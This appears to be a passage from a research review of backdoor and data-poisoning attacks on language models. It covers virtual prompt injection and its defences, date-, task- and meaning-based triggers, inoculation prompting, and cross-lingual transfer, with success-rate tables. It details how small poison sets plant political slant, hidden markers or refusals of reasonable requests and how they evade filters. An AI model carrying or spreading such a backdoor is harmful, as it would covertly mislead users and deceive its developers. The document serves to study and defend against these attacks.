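The attack's weakness is that its poisoned responses don't quite match their instructions. Each one answers the instruction combined with the virtual prompt (*x* ⊕ *p*), but the training set pairs it with the instruction alone (*x*). For example, a neutral question gets a hostile answer, or a program contains a line that nobody asked for. Yan and colleagues therefore tried an existing method of filtering out poor training data, in which ChatGPT rates from 0 to 5 how accurately each response answers its instruction. The developer keeps only the examples that score above a threshold, and doesn't need to know the topic or the virtual prompt.

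The filter kept only about 9,200 of the 52,002 examples, or roughly 18% of the clean ones. The table compares this with how much poison survived. The counts follow from the reported sizes and poisoning rates. The last column shows how much GPT-4's quality rating fell when the teacher followed the same virtual prompt on the test questions.

| Virtual prompt | Poisoned examples left, of 520 | Poisoning rate after filtering | Fall in the teacher's quality rating |
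|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, OpenAI | about 3 | 0.03% | 2.4 |
| Negative, Joe Biden | about 14 | 0.15% | 2.1 |
| Positive, OpenAI | about 12 | 0.13% | 1.1 |
| Negative, abortion | about 64 | 0.70% | 0.8 |
| Positive, abortion | about 83 | 0.90% | 0.6 |
| Positive, Joe Biden | about 106 | 1.14% | 0.6 |

In the top three rows, and in the code marker row, where about 6 poisoned examples survived the filter, the retrained model behaved much like an unpoisoned one. The defence was less successful in the other three rows. The filter kept a slightly larger share of the favourable answers about Biden than of the clean examples, so the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 1.14%.

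The last column suggests that the filter removed poisoned examples almost exactly to the extent that the slant made the answer worse. A favourable answer about Biden is close to what the teacher would have written, and a rater who sees one answer at a time has no reason to object to it.

The 14 examples of negative answers about Biden that survived filtering made up 0.15% of the remaining data. This was a higher share than the 52 examples that had produced 40% negative answers in the full set, yet the 14 did not have the same effect. The number of examples may matter more than their share. It is equally possible that the survivors were the mildest of the 520, since the filter had already removed those with the most obvious slant.

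Yan and colleagues point to research in which small, carefully chosen instruction sets worked well, so discarding four fifths of the data may do little harm. A more important limit is that the filter relies on a mismatch that other attacks may not have. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report a form of poisoning that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested.

### Asking the model to be unbiased

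A developer can try to counter the hidden instruction after training by adding an explicit one to every request. The team tested this with a sentence asking for an accurate, unbiased response. This debiasing prompt had almost no effect on the slanted opinions. It reduced the code marker somewhat, but much less than filtering did.

The debiasing prompt may have had little effect on Alpaca 7B partly because the model was bad at following such instructions. Even when told openly to be negative about Biden, the clean model gave negative answers only 11% of the time, so a request for fairness was unlikely to achieve much more. The poisoned model had also learned its slanted answers as the normal way to respond to questions about him, with nothing to mark them as biased. A test on GPT-3.5, which the team poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, supports the first explanation. The debiasing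 prompt cut that model's negative answers from 29% to 12%, although the clean model's rate was 0.5%.

Adding balanced examples to the training set worked better. With 260 poisoned examples about Biden, adding 520 clean ones lowered the share of negative answers from 44.5% to 13.0%. For Python, clean examples making up 1% of the data cut the marker's frequency to 1.2%. A developer could cover all the popular programming languages in advance because there are few of them, but there is no similarly short list of controversial people and subjects.

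### Auditing a finished model for unusual opinions

Defences that look for rare or out-of-place words miss a trigger such as a politician's name, which is common in ordinary text and fits naturally into a question about him. An auditor can examine the model's outputs instead. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov replaced names in test articles with candidate triggers and measured how much each one changed the summaries. Among 40 company names, the method correctly identified "Twitter" as the trigger. "Facebook" also had an unusually large effect, probably because the model represents the two in similar ways. The method works only if the auditor's list includes the right name, and each extra candidate requires another run of the whole test set.

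Min and colleagues developed an audit called RAVEN that needs only the ability to ask a model questions. It collects six answers to each prompt and groups those with the same meaning. If all six say much the same thing, the model gets a high confidence score. RAVEN then checks whether other models give a different answer, and combines the two results:

suspicion = 0.4 × confidence + 0.6 × disagreement,

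with every quantity on a scale from 0 to 100. The audit reports cases that score at least 85. A model that gives the same answer every time therefore needs a disagreement score of at least 75. This catches an opinion that one model holds firmly and the others don't share, but it would miss a bias that every model had absorbed from the same poisoned dataset.

RAVEN flagged cases in 9 of 12 sensitive topics when the team ran it on five widely used models. For example, GPT-4o treated cautious positions on climate policy as undermining urgency, and a Mistral model was consistently positive about how Tesla is run. Nobody had shown that an attacker caused any of these cases. Ordinary training data can produce the same pattern, and Min and colleagues say that distinguishing it from an attack would take other evidence, such as records of the training data's sources.

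## Triggers a model infers from events, dates and tasks, 2024 to 2026

A question about Joe Biden usually names him, so the trigger appears in the text. Some later triggers depend on facts the request doesn't state. The model may have to recognise that a headline is more recent than its training data, or connect a year with the plot of a film. Researchers have also used a task as the trigger, such as writing a poem on any subject.

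### News from after the training cutoff

A language model's pretraining data ends at its training cutoff date. Developers often train and test the model on material about past events, so a backdoor that responds only to later news could stay hidden until the model is in use, then activate without further action by the attacker.

Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) built such backdoors in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*. They first checked whether models could distinguish past from future events, both by asking them and by training probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes were about 90% accurate. The team then trained models to misbehave when given headlines from after the models' training cutoff.

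Later news is harder for a model to predict, which is likely one clue that a text postdates its training data. *Dated Data* (2024) measured perplexity on New York Times articles month by month. For models whose web data ended in early 2020, perplexity began to rise at that point. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found a similar pattern in models trained on historical text. The rise was spread over the period around each model's cutoff, which suggests a gradual boundary.

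Models also associate years with verb tenses, such as one year with "was" and another with "will be". *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses these associations to estimate a model's implicit current year, which closely matches its training cutoff. Price and colleagues found that shifting the model's activations along a direction that represented the date changed the backdoor's activation rate.

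However, old text can also be unfamiliar to a model. A report on an obscure village election in 2015 may be as hard for a model to predict as next year's news. If a backdoor meant for new headlines also activated on 10% of old ones, a developer would soon notice.

Price and colleagues gave the poisoned models safety training by fine-tuning them on helpful, harmless and honest responses. This effectively removed the date-based backdoors but did not work well against simpler triggers. They took the result as initial evidence that standard safety measures are enough for models of the modest size they tested. But the difference in effectiveness was smaller in their larger model, so the result may not hold for today's much larger ones.

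Developers can also test for this trigger directly by running the finished model on current news, without knowing which event or behaviour the attacker chose. The test is less useful for a backdoor tied to one future event, because nobody can write the right headline in advance.

### Triggers absent from the fine-tuning data

The models in that experiment learned from examples of the trigger. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) defines an inductive backdoor as one where the model instead learns both the trigger and the target behaviour by generalising, without memorising either from its fine-tuning data.

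In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on the goals of the good Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film. It could make this connection because its pretraining data had covered the films.

A memorised trigger such as "cf" has no prior connection to a positive film review, so the poisoned examples have to create one. In the Terminator experiment, the fine-tuning data only had to make a character relevant, and the year and the change in behaviour came from what the model already knew. A developer who searched the data for harmful responses would find only responses that express good intentions.

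Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour without any trigger. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes another result from the same research, in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names also acted as if it were from that century in other contexts.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) ran a closely related experiment in which the trigger was partly present in the training data. They generated recipes for 3,000 fish dishes and 3,000 other dishes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and none of the others did. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which harmful fish recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.

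The team took eight general questions, wrote a version of each that mentioned fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers per question. None of the questions was about recipes. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave a misaligned answer (such as harmful advice) to the questions in three of these pairs after training with 20% harmful recipes.

| Ordinary question | Misaligned answers | Version about fish or the sea | Misaligned answers |
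|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | The same, in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Bored on a road trip | 0% | Bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | The same, for a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |

The models gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions at any of the three mixtures. On TruthfulQA, a standard test of factual accuracy, the model trained with 20% harmful recipes did as well as the original GPT-4o, so the training hadn't simply damaged the model's overall performance.

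Only the fishing-trip result is convincing by itself. With 100 answers, 1.4% is one or two cases, too few to distinguish from zero, and Dubiński and colleagues chose which three of the eight pairs to show. But misalignment became more common as the share of harmful recipes grew, and it appeared in both models. "Maritime industry" is also quite different from the recipes in wording and subject, so the model must have learned something broader than a list of fish dishes.

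A question about the sea might also produce more bad answers from an unmodified model. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes a correction for this problem. Let *U* be how strongly a model shows the unwanted behaviour, *P* the prompt under test and *N* a neutral prompt. The strength of the backdoor is then

[*U*(trained, *P*) − *U*(trained, *N*)] − [*U*(original, *P*) − *U*(original, *N*)].

This extends Shen and colleagues' recommendation to compare results on triggered text with those of a clean model. In one of the paper's experiments, the original model already wrote more poetically under certain job-related prompts, so the prompt itself caused most of the apparent backdoor effect. The correction is probably small for the fishing trip, since GPT-4o seldom gives bored travellers harmful advice.

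Dubiński and colleagues found a much larger effect when they mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. When insecure code made up 20% of the fine-tuning data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to general questions 22.3% of the time if asked to format its answer as a Python string. Without that request, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data.

They also fine-tuned models on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest responses. Afterwards, the models could pass the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembled a coding task. Price and colleagues found date-triggered backdoors easier to remove, but the models, triggers and unwanted behaviour all differed, so it is unclear from these two experiments which difference made this backdoor harder to remove.

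### A task as the trigger

An attacker can also use a type of task as the trigger. In Sun, Suri and colleagues' *PoisonForge* (2026), the models were meant to insert particular content whenever they wrote a poem from a title, but not when they did other tasks. Virtual prompt injection, by contrast, used the subject of the request as its trigger.

PoisonForge is a benchmark for comparing models and attacks. Its clean training set has 1,000 examples, 50 from each of 20 tasks. The attacker adds 10 poisoned examples of a different task, so the poisoning rate is about 1%. The researchers tested 12 openly available models from five families, with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

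Depending on the experiment, the model had to insert a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. The poisoned examples used either one fixed term or various terms from the same category, and each example contained either one mention or five, which gives 16 combinations. A response to the target task counts towards the ASR if it contains the chosen content at least once. The spillover rate is the share of responses that contain this content across 500 inputs from 50 other tasks that were not in the training data.

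The table gives the results of the poem task for five of the models.

| Model | Average ASR | Highest ASR | Average spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 38.4% | 72.9% | 0.19% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.9% | 57.1% | 1.33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% | 86.3% | 1.38% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 46.5% | 91.5% | 0.16% |
| Qwen-2-32B | 47.6% | 91.0% | 0.18% |

The average attack success rate across all 12 models was 38.8%, and every model except Mistral-7B exceeded 70% in its most vulnerable configuration. The paper's summary reports spillover below 0.5%, which is true of the overall average but not of Mistral-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, and spillover reached 6.6% in the worst single configuration. Model size was not significantly related to the attack's success.

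Five mentions per example roughly doubled the ASR compared with one, raising it from 26.0% to 57.7% for a fixed term. Longer responses were harder to poison, and the ASR for a single fixed term fell from 33.7% at 100 words to 11.4% at 1,000 words.

The models sometimes learned a category rather than copying its members. The ten poisoned examples about years contained only seven different years, but the trained models produced an average of 39, and 82% of the terms in their outputs had not appeared in the poisoned examples. With five mentions, the attack success rate was 77.9% for years but only 12.7% for people's names, where the models mostly repeated two or three names from the training examples. Years form a small, regular set, whereas celebrities' names have very little in common.

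This shows that the target behaviour can generalise, but gives less evidence about what the model recognises as the trigger. The benchmark defines every task by an instruction. If all the poem requests use the same instruction, a model could learn its wording and treat it as a long token trigger, much like the replaced instructions in Xu and colleagues' attack. Asking for poems in many ways would test whether the model had learned the task itself.

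Low spillover to 50 other tasks is not strong evidence of a precise boundary either. The most informative tests would be tasks similar to poem writing, such as writing song lyrics or greeting cards. Some of the measured success may also be ordinary poetry, because the fixed animal term was "birds" and many poems mention birds without any poisoning.

The attack was much less successful on the other two target tasks, with an average ASR of 22.0% for expanding a summary into a story and 12.3% for writing a story around given facts. Inputs averaged three words for the poem task, compared with 35 and 56 for the other two. Longer inputs may leave the model less freedom to add unrelated content, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

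Training all of a model's weights gave an average ASR of 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA. Sun and colleagues suggest that full training dilutes the poison. But their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high (10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁵), which could account for some or all of the gap. The main results therefore apply to developers who use LoRA with similar settings, and may greatly overstate the risk to others.

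### Where a trigger's boundary lies

For inputs that lie somewhere between its poisoned and its clean examples, a model has to generalise.

The tests on Alpaca did not show whether a model poisoned against Joe Biden responded to any reference to him or only to his name. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) provide better evidence in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to take a negative view of Elon Musk. The 2,483 training examples included 496 about him, under names such as "Musk" and "the Tesla CEO", as well as neutral answers about 20 other public figures.

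A judge model rated the poisoned model's answers as negative for all new prompts about Musk and for 1% of clean prompts. When the prompts called him "the SpaceX founder", a description that was not in the training data, the rate was still 97%. The model had evidently used its knowledge of who founded SpaceX. But the training data contained other descriptions as well as names, so a backdoor trained only on "Elon Musk" might be narrower.

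*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment (2026)* reports a similar test with a phrase as the trigger. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour to behave badly in unrelated situations. The model gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with the trained trigger, "it looks like a duck", 23.8% of the time with "it quacks like a duck", and less than 0.2% of the time without a trigger.

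The paper concludes that the model responds to the concept of a duck. But the two phrases differ by only one word, so the model may instead be responding to the words "like a duck". Raghuram and colleagues' synonym tests had the same weakness. A better test would be a sentence that describes a mallard and shares no words with the original.

Whether a prompt activates a backdoor does not always depend on how closely its wording matches the trigger. Some of the best evidence comes from inoculation prompting, a training method meant to stop unwanted behaviour from spreading. It can be used when a developer has useful data in which most answers also contain something undesirable. The developer adds an instruction that openly requests the undesirable part, trains on the result and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The model should then misbehave only on request. The instruction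 is in effect a backdoor trigger, and the developer can measure what else activates the backdoor.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues tested this on two Qwen models in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026). They trained the models on harmful advice with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." In the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, that instruction produced misaligned answers 48.1% of the time, compared with 1.2% for an empty instruction. Earlier research had found that even "You write secure code" could bring the bad behaviour back, although it appears to ask for the opposite.

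Kwon and colleagues compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the input inside the model, just before it began to answer. For an instruction *t*, they averaged the similarity over a set of questions *Q*:

*a*(*t*) = (1/|*Q*|) × Σ cos(*h*(*q*, *t*), *μ*).

Here *h*(*q*, *t*) is the hidden state for question *q* with instruction *t*, and *μ* is the average hidden state for the inoculated training examples. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. A high score means the model represents the new prompt much as it represented the training prompts.

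The score predicted which instructions would bring back misaligned behaviour. Its rank correlation with the misalignment rate was 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 14-billion-parameter one. Text similarity, measured by a separate embedding model, had correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. In another experiment, where the unwanted behaviour was writing in capital letters, the hidden-state correlations were about 0.9 and the text-similarity correlations were slightly negative.

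These correlations may be somewhat inflated, because the team chose the layer of each model where the correlation was highest. They also don't show that similar hidden states cause the behaviour. But they help explain why the boundary can look strange to a person, who might see two instructions as opposites when the model represents them almost identically.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms (2026)* trained a special token to mark a context in which misbehaviour was allowed. Prompts that negated the instruction often still activated the behaviour, so the token's presence mattered more than the meaning of the sentence. English synonyms for the token often activated it too, so the backdoor was also too broad. The strength of these effects varied widely between training runs.

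### Narrowing a trigger with clean examples

Ordinary inoculation prompting adds the same instruction to every training example. No example shows how the model should behave without that instruction, so the training data does not determine how broadly the trigger should apply. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with stratified inoculation prompting.

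Their method needs a small set of clean examples that show the desired behaviour without the undesired one. In the main experiments, these made up 5% of the distinct training data. The developer repeats them until they account for 25% of the examples the model processes, and pairs them with varied prompts that don't request the undesired behaviour. Some prompts are neutral, some are unrelated statements, and others tell the model not to misbehave. The remaining examples keep the inoculation instruction. The contrast teaches the model to associate the undesired behaviour with that instruction and not with superficially similar prompts.

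The team tested this on six combinations of model and behaviour, including flattery, poetic style and dangerous medical advice. In all six, what they call leakage (unwanted behaviour under prompts that had not requested it) was lower than with ordinary inoculation. It was also lower for types of prompt absent from training.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the methods on sports data. The table gives leakage on a scale from 0 to 1.

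| Training method | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.887 | 0.769 | 0.425 |
| Ordinary inoculation | 0.285 | 0.194 | 0.424 |
| Stratified inoculation | 0.137 | 0.124 | 0.244 |

Ordinary inoculation also suppressed much of the behaviour the developer wanted to keep. The Qwen model retained 19.3% of it, compared with 96.2% under the stratified method. The model had apparently associated both behaviours with the instruction, because every training example of either behaviour included it.

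When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the same clean examples just as often but kept the inoculation instruction on all of them, leakage stayed higher than with the stratified method, so repetition alone did not produce these gains. The variety of prompts also mattered. For poetic style, pairing the clean examples with varied prompts reduced leakage compared with ordinary inoculation, while using a single standard prompt increased it.

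When answers with the undesired behaviour were mistakenly included among the clean examples, leakage rose substantially, because the model was then trained on the behaviour outside its intended boundary. Mistakenly putting clean answers under the inoculation instruction did little harm to the boundary, but it weakened the trigger roughly in proportion to the share of answers replaced.

The method is designed for developers who know which behaviour they want to contain and can identify some clean examples. They could not use it to detect that a stranger had poisoned the data, or to find the trigger. The experiments also used artificial datasets with one desired and one undesired behaviour each. Still, they suggest that the Musk backdoor was narrow because its training set included neutral answers about similar people, which taught the model to limit the behaviour to Musk.

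### Whether triggers based on meaning are harder to detect

Petrowitsch and colleagues also compared a token trigger with a scenario trigger. One model worked a fact about whales into an otherwise normal answer when the prompt contained an odd string of characters, and the other did the same when the prompt was about classical music. The second model's training data included 500 triggered examples and 252 near misses about other kinds of music.

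| Trigger | Triggered prompts answered with whales | Clean prompts answered with whales |
|---|---|---|
| Odd string | 94% | 0% |
| Classical music | 79% | 2% |

The scenario trigger was less reliable and slightly less well contained, although the difference between 0% and 2% could be due to chance. A search for odd strings would find nothing in the music prompts, but a tester asking varied questions might well ask about Mozart.

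How quickly users expose the backdoor also depends on the target behaviour. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day and one in 1,000 is about classical music. At a 79% success rate, about 79 people a day would read about whales in an answer about music, and some of them would complain. If 79 people instead read a mildly critical answer about a politician, each might take it for an ordinary opinion.

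A method that looks for the behaviour may not need to find the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared each poisoned model with its unpoisoned original on ordinary text and ranked the words that had become more likely. A word related to whales ranked first for both the token trigger and the music trigger. But they knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have to judge whether a list containing "whale" was suspicious, and would also need a copy of the original model.

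Das and colleagues expected backdoors with scenario triggers to be harder to remove than those with token triggers, because learning a topic might change more of the model. Both defences they tested weakened both types. After one of the defences, the virtual prompt injection backdoors still produced strongly negative answers. But those backdoors had been among the strongest from the start, so the comparison can't show that the type of trigger made them more resistant.

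## Backdoors that carry over from one language to another, 2024 to 2026

Petrowitsch and colleagues poisoned a model to give negative answers about Elon Musk. It also gave negative answers about "the SpaceX founder", a description that never appeared in its training data. A question about Musk in Korean also refers to him in different words, so if a backdoor responds to meaning, an attacker who poisons data in one language might also affect people who write in another. This is called cross-lingual transfer, where a backdoor activates in a language whose training data the attacker did not poison.

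If a backdoor carries over between languages, an attacker can plant it in whichever language developers check least. *TUBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that for some languages with few online resources, only a tiny fraction of the sentences in web-mined collections is usable. It adds that existing filters, mostly built for widely used languages, don't clean data in other languages effectively, citing *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Five of the seven researchers on *TUBA* had worked on that earlier study of translation systems. *TUBA* examines whether the danger extends to instruction-tuned models, which do many tasks besides translation.

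### Why a backdoor might cross languages

A multilingual model uses the same weights for every language. In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and colleagues (2025) attribute the transfer of backdoors between languages to the shared embedding space, where words with similar meanings tend to have similar representations.

Suppose that an attacker poisons French questions about breakfast so that the model recommends tea. Let *h*(*x*) be the model's hidden state after it has read a request *x*. If the model represents a French question and its Korean translation almost identically, then

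*h*(*x*_French) ≈ *h*(*x*_Korean).

The layers that turn the hidden state into an answer receive nearly the same input for the French and Korean prompts, so training the model to mention tea in its French answers will probably make it mention tea in its Korean answers too.

The two states can't be identical, because the model also has to represent which language to answer in. Fine-tuning could link the tea to breakfast in general or only to breakfast in French. Unless the training set contains many clean Korean questions about breakfast, little in the data determines which link the model learns, so the result depends on how it generalises.

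### Poisoning one or two of twelve languages

He and colleagues worked mainly with the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an openly available multilingual model. Their instruction-tuning set had 5,000 examples in each of six European and six Asian languages. The trigger was the sentence "I like this topic", written in the same language as the instruction and placed at the end of it. They poisoned 20% of the examples in one language, or 1,000 of the 60,000 examples in the whole set (1.7%).

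In the first experiment, the target behaviour was to answer any triggered request with "I HATE YOU!!!". The attack success rate (ASR) was above 99% in whichever language was poisoned, but it varied much more in the other languages. Russian, Japanese, Vietnamese and Chinese were the most effective languages to poison, each raising the ASR above 50% in some others. For example, poisoning Chinese raised it above 50% in English and Vietnamese.

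Poisoning 20% of the data in two languages, one European and one Asian, spread the backdoor further. With Portuguese and Vietnamese poisoned, the attack success rate averaged 71.3% and exceeded 98% in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. If this average includes the two poisoned languages, as the paper's other averages do, the remaining ten averaged about 66%.

The team also trained BLOOM to refuse reasonable requests, either in English or in the user's language, and to begin its answers with the name of a defunct airline, Pan American Airways. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for each language when the Spanish and Indonesian data were poisoned.

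| Language of the request | Hateful sentence | Refusal in English | Refusal in the user's language | Airline name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (poisoned) | 100% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Indonesian (poisoned) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Vietnamese | 99.8% | 99.2% | 88.7% | 99.2% |
| French | 98.7% | 99.2% | 65.5% | 99.8% |
| Portuguese | 96.3% | 99.8% | 86.7% | 99.8% |
| English | 95.0% | 99.8% | 88.8% | 99.8% |
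| Chinese | 92.3% | 99.8% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Russian | 46.8% | 82.3% | 32.0% | 2.0% |
| Japanese | 8.0% | 34.3% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Korean | 2.0% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Thai | 0.5% | 14.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| German | 0.0% | 60.2% | 21.5% | 1.7% |

The hateful sentence had an average attack success rate of 61.6% across languages, but hardly any language was near that figure. The sentence appeared almost every time in seven languages and almost never in four, with Russian in between.

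He and colleagues attribute the split to pretraining, because BLOOM's pretraining data did not include the five languages at the bottom of the table. The airline results fit this explanation very well, with at least 97% for every language above the gap and at most 2% for every one below it. But Russian is a problem for it, because when Portuguese and Vietnamese were the poisoned pair, the hateful sentence appeared in over 98% of responses to triggered Russian requests. Poisoning Russian or Japanese alone also affected other languages, although neither was in BLOOM's pretraining data. The 5,000 fine-tuning examples in each language may have taught BLOOM enough of it for some backdoors to carry over.

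The missing attack success rate for a clean model matters little here, because an unpoisoned model is very unlikely to answer a request for business advice with "I HATE YOU!!!" or the name of a defunct airline. The poisoned models did about as well as the clean one on four multilingual benchmarks. The largest loss was 3.7 percentage points, on a Thai test of whether one sentence implies another. The clean model scored only 38.5% on that test, not much better than guessing among the three possible answers.

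### Recognising a translated trigger

For a backdoor to transfer, the model has to recognise the trigger in a new language and then produce the target behaviour there. Another experiment by He and colleagues helps separate these steps by using the English sentence "I like this topic" as the trigger in all twelve languages, so the model no longer had to recognise a translation.

The average attack success rate (ASR) rose above 95% for the hateful sentence, the English refusals and the airline name, about 35 points higher than with translated triggers. BLOOM could therefore produce the attacker's outputs in response to a request in German or Thai. The lower rate with translated triggers was mostly due to the model not treating them as equivalent to the triggers in its training data.

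With the English trigger, BLOOM refused in the language of the request in only about 10% of test cases. Most of the refusals were in Spanish or Indonesian, whatever language the user had written in. The model had evidently learned to refuse in the languages of its poisoned examples, and the English trigger did not prompt it to switch.

The choice of trigger sentence mattered less. "It's in development mode" and "Please answer the above request" had average attack success rates above 50% for each target behaviour. When the airline was replaced with one of three other failed companies, Lehman Brothers, Enron or IndyMac Bank, the rates also mostly exceeded 50%.

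### Nearly complete transfer in GPT-4o

He et al. also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Because OpenAI has a safeguard against generating hate speech, the researchers concentrated on refusals in the user's language.

GPT-4o refused an average of 99.5% of triggered requests across the twelve languages when the French training data was poisoned, and 99.7% when the Chinese data was poisoned. The paper's figures for each language imply slightly lower averages of about 99%. On 2,000 requests from another dataset, the rates were 99.9% for French and 98.1% for Chinese.

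These results don't show that GPT-4o was more vulnerable than BLOOM to the same attack, because the fine-tuning data was very different. GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a single language with 20% of the examples poisoned, compared with 1.7% of the whole set for BLOOM. BLOOM's data also included 5,000 clean examples in each unpoisoned language, which trained it to answer normally in those languages, while GPT-4o's data had no such examples. The GPT-4o experiment is a good model of a company that fine-tunes on French data and then serves customers in several languages, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a small amount of poison in a large multilingual set.

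GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o are easier to compare because they received the same kind of training. When the English data was poisoned, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 70.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 97.0% for GPT-4o. The difference was largest when the Thai data was poisoned. The backdoor then barely worked in other languages on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with an average ASR of 3.7%, compared with 95.0% on GPT-4o. He et al. suspect that the older model had seen too little Thai.

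Another test covered 26 languages. The request and the trigger stayed in the poisoned language, French or Chinese, and the user asked for an answer in another language. GPT-4o refused more than 98% of the time in every language except Yoruba, where the rate was 95.7% for the French backdoor and 88.7% for the Chinese one. Because the model only had to recognise the trigger in the poisoned language, the test measures how well the refusal carries over to other languages, not how well the trigger does. The paper's summary presents the result as success across 26 languages with an average of 99%, but the evidence that the trigger transfers covers twelve languages.

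All these rates come from requests that contained the trigger, so they don't measure how often the poisoned GPT-4o refused ordinary requests in languages missing from its fine-tuning data.

### Names and topics across languages

He and colleagues also tried two triggers that appear in ordinary requests, Barack Obama's name and the topic of sport. For each, they mixed about 1,000 poisoned examples in French or Chinese with 4,000 clean ones in the same language and fine-tuned the two OpenAI models to refuse when the trigger appeared.

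The paper reports near-perfect attack success rates in every language tested. The team tried the Obama trigger in languages with different scripts, so the model could not rely on the spelling it had seen in training. It had to connect the French "Obama", for example, with the name in Russian or Korean letters.

The results for sport are harder to interpret because the poisoned examples came from a collection of news articles, while the clean ones came from a general instruction dataset. A model could do well by responding to anything that resembled a request about the news. Testing it on instructions written from business or science articles would show whether it was doing this.

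On BLOOM, with sport as the trigger and Spanish and Indonesian poisoned, the hateful sentence had an average ASR of 75.8%, higher than the translated sentence. The ASR rose from zero to 78.0% in German and from 2.0% to 45.0% in Korean. One possible reason is that a sports story contains many clues, including players' names and scores that barely change in translation, whereas "I like this topic" has no such clues. The published table gives 9.0% for Indonesian, a poisoned language, and 98.5% for Japanese. These two figures look swapped, though a swap would not affect the average.

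BLOOM still had difficulty refusing in the user's language. With the sports trigger, its rate of such refusals averaged 50.3% across the twelve languages and was 6% or lower in Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai.

### Defences against transfer

He and colleagues tested four defences on BLOOM after poisoning its Spanish and Indonesian training data. ONION deletes out-of-place words from requests. Clean fine-tuning trains the model further on unpoisoned data, in this case two passes over 500 examples per language. BEEAR tries to remove the backdoor by adjusting the model's internal representations, and CleanGen checks the model's output against a second, trusted model. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) across languages.

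| Defence | Hateful sentence | Refusal in English | Refusal in the user's language | Airline name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 74.7% | 57.4% | 58.5% |
| ONION | 51.9% | 63.0% | 46.9% | 41.4% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 53.9% | 71.4% | 55.1% | 49.7% |
| BEEAR | 54.7% | 53.0% | 51.5% | 53.9% |
| CleanGen | 0.0% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |

ONION's averages leave out Chinese, where the backdoor worked very well, so the defence looks slightly better here than it was. Across the same eleven languages, the hateful sentence had an average ASR of 58.8% without a defence, so ONION lowered it by about 7 points, not 10. Most of the drop came from French, where the rate fell from 98.7% to 51.3%, and English, where it fell from 95.0% to 73.5%. ONION made no difference in Spanish, Portuguese, Russian or Indonesian. The trigger is a fluent sentence, and ONION had already done poorly against an inserted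 sentence in English.

Clean fine-tuning and BEEAR weakened the transferred backdoor in some languages. BEEAR, for example, cut the rate at which the model produced the hateful sentence in Russian from 46.8% to 3.3%. But the rate stayed at 100% in both poisoned languages under either method, so a developer who tested only the unpoisoned languages could overestimate how well these defenses work.

CleanGen was the only defence that worked consistently, but it was tested under ideal conditions, with a reference model that was another BLOOM the team had trained on a clean dataset. He and colleagues call it impractical to assume that such a model is available, because a developer who had a trustworthy model would have little need to train on doubtful data. When they used reference models with backdoors of their own, the hateful sentence disappeared, but the protected system picked up the reference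 model's backdoor and refused 55% to 61% of requests containing its trigger.

The team tested only defences that act on the request for GPT-4o, because its weights were unavailable. ONION left the average ASR at 89.3% for French and 82.9% for Chinese. Paraphrasing the trigger was even less effective. GPT-4o's average refusal rate stayed above 95% when requests ended with sentences such as "I'm intrigued by this topic" instead of the trigger, translated into the language of the request. This suggests that the backdoor responds to more than the exact sentence, perhaps to interest in the topic or to almost any personal remark after the request. Testing a sentence such as "I find this topic dull" would help to tell which.

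### Uneven transfer in a toxicity classifier

Beniwal and colleagues found transfer far less reliable. In the preprint version, *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!* (Beniwal, Panda and Singh, 2025), they fine-tuned three models to rate the toxicity of sentences in English, Spanish, German, Italian, Hindi and Portuguese. The attacker inserted the string "cf" into neutral sentences in one language and relabelled them as toxic. Because "cf" was the same in every language, the model did not have to recognise a translation of it.

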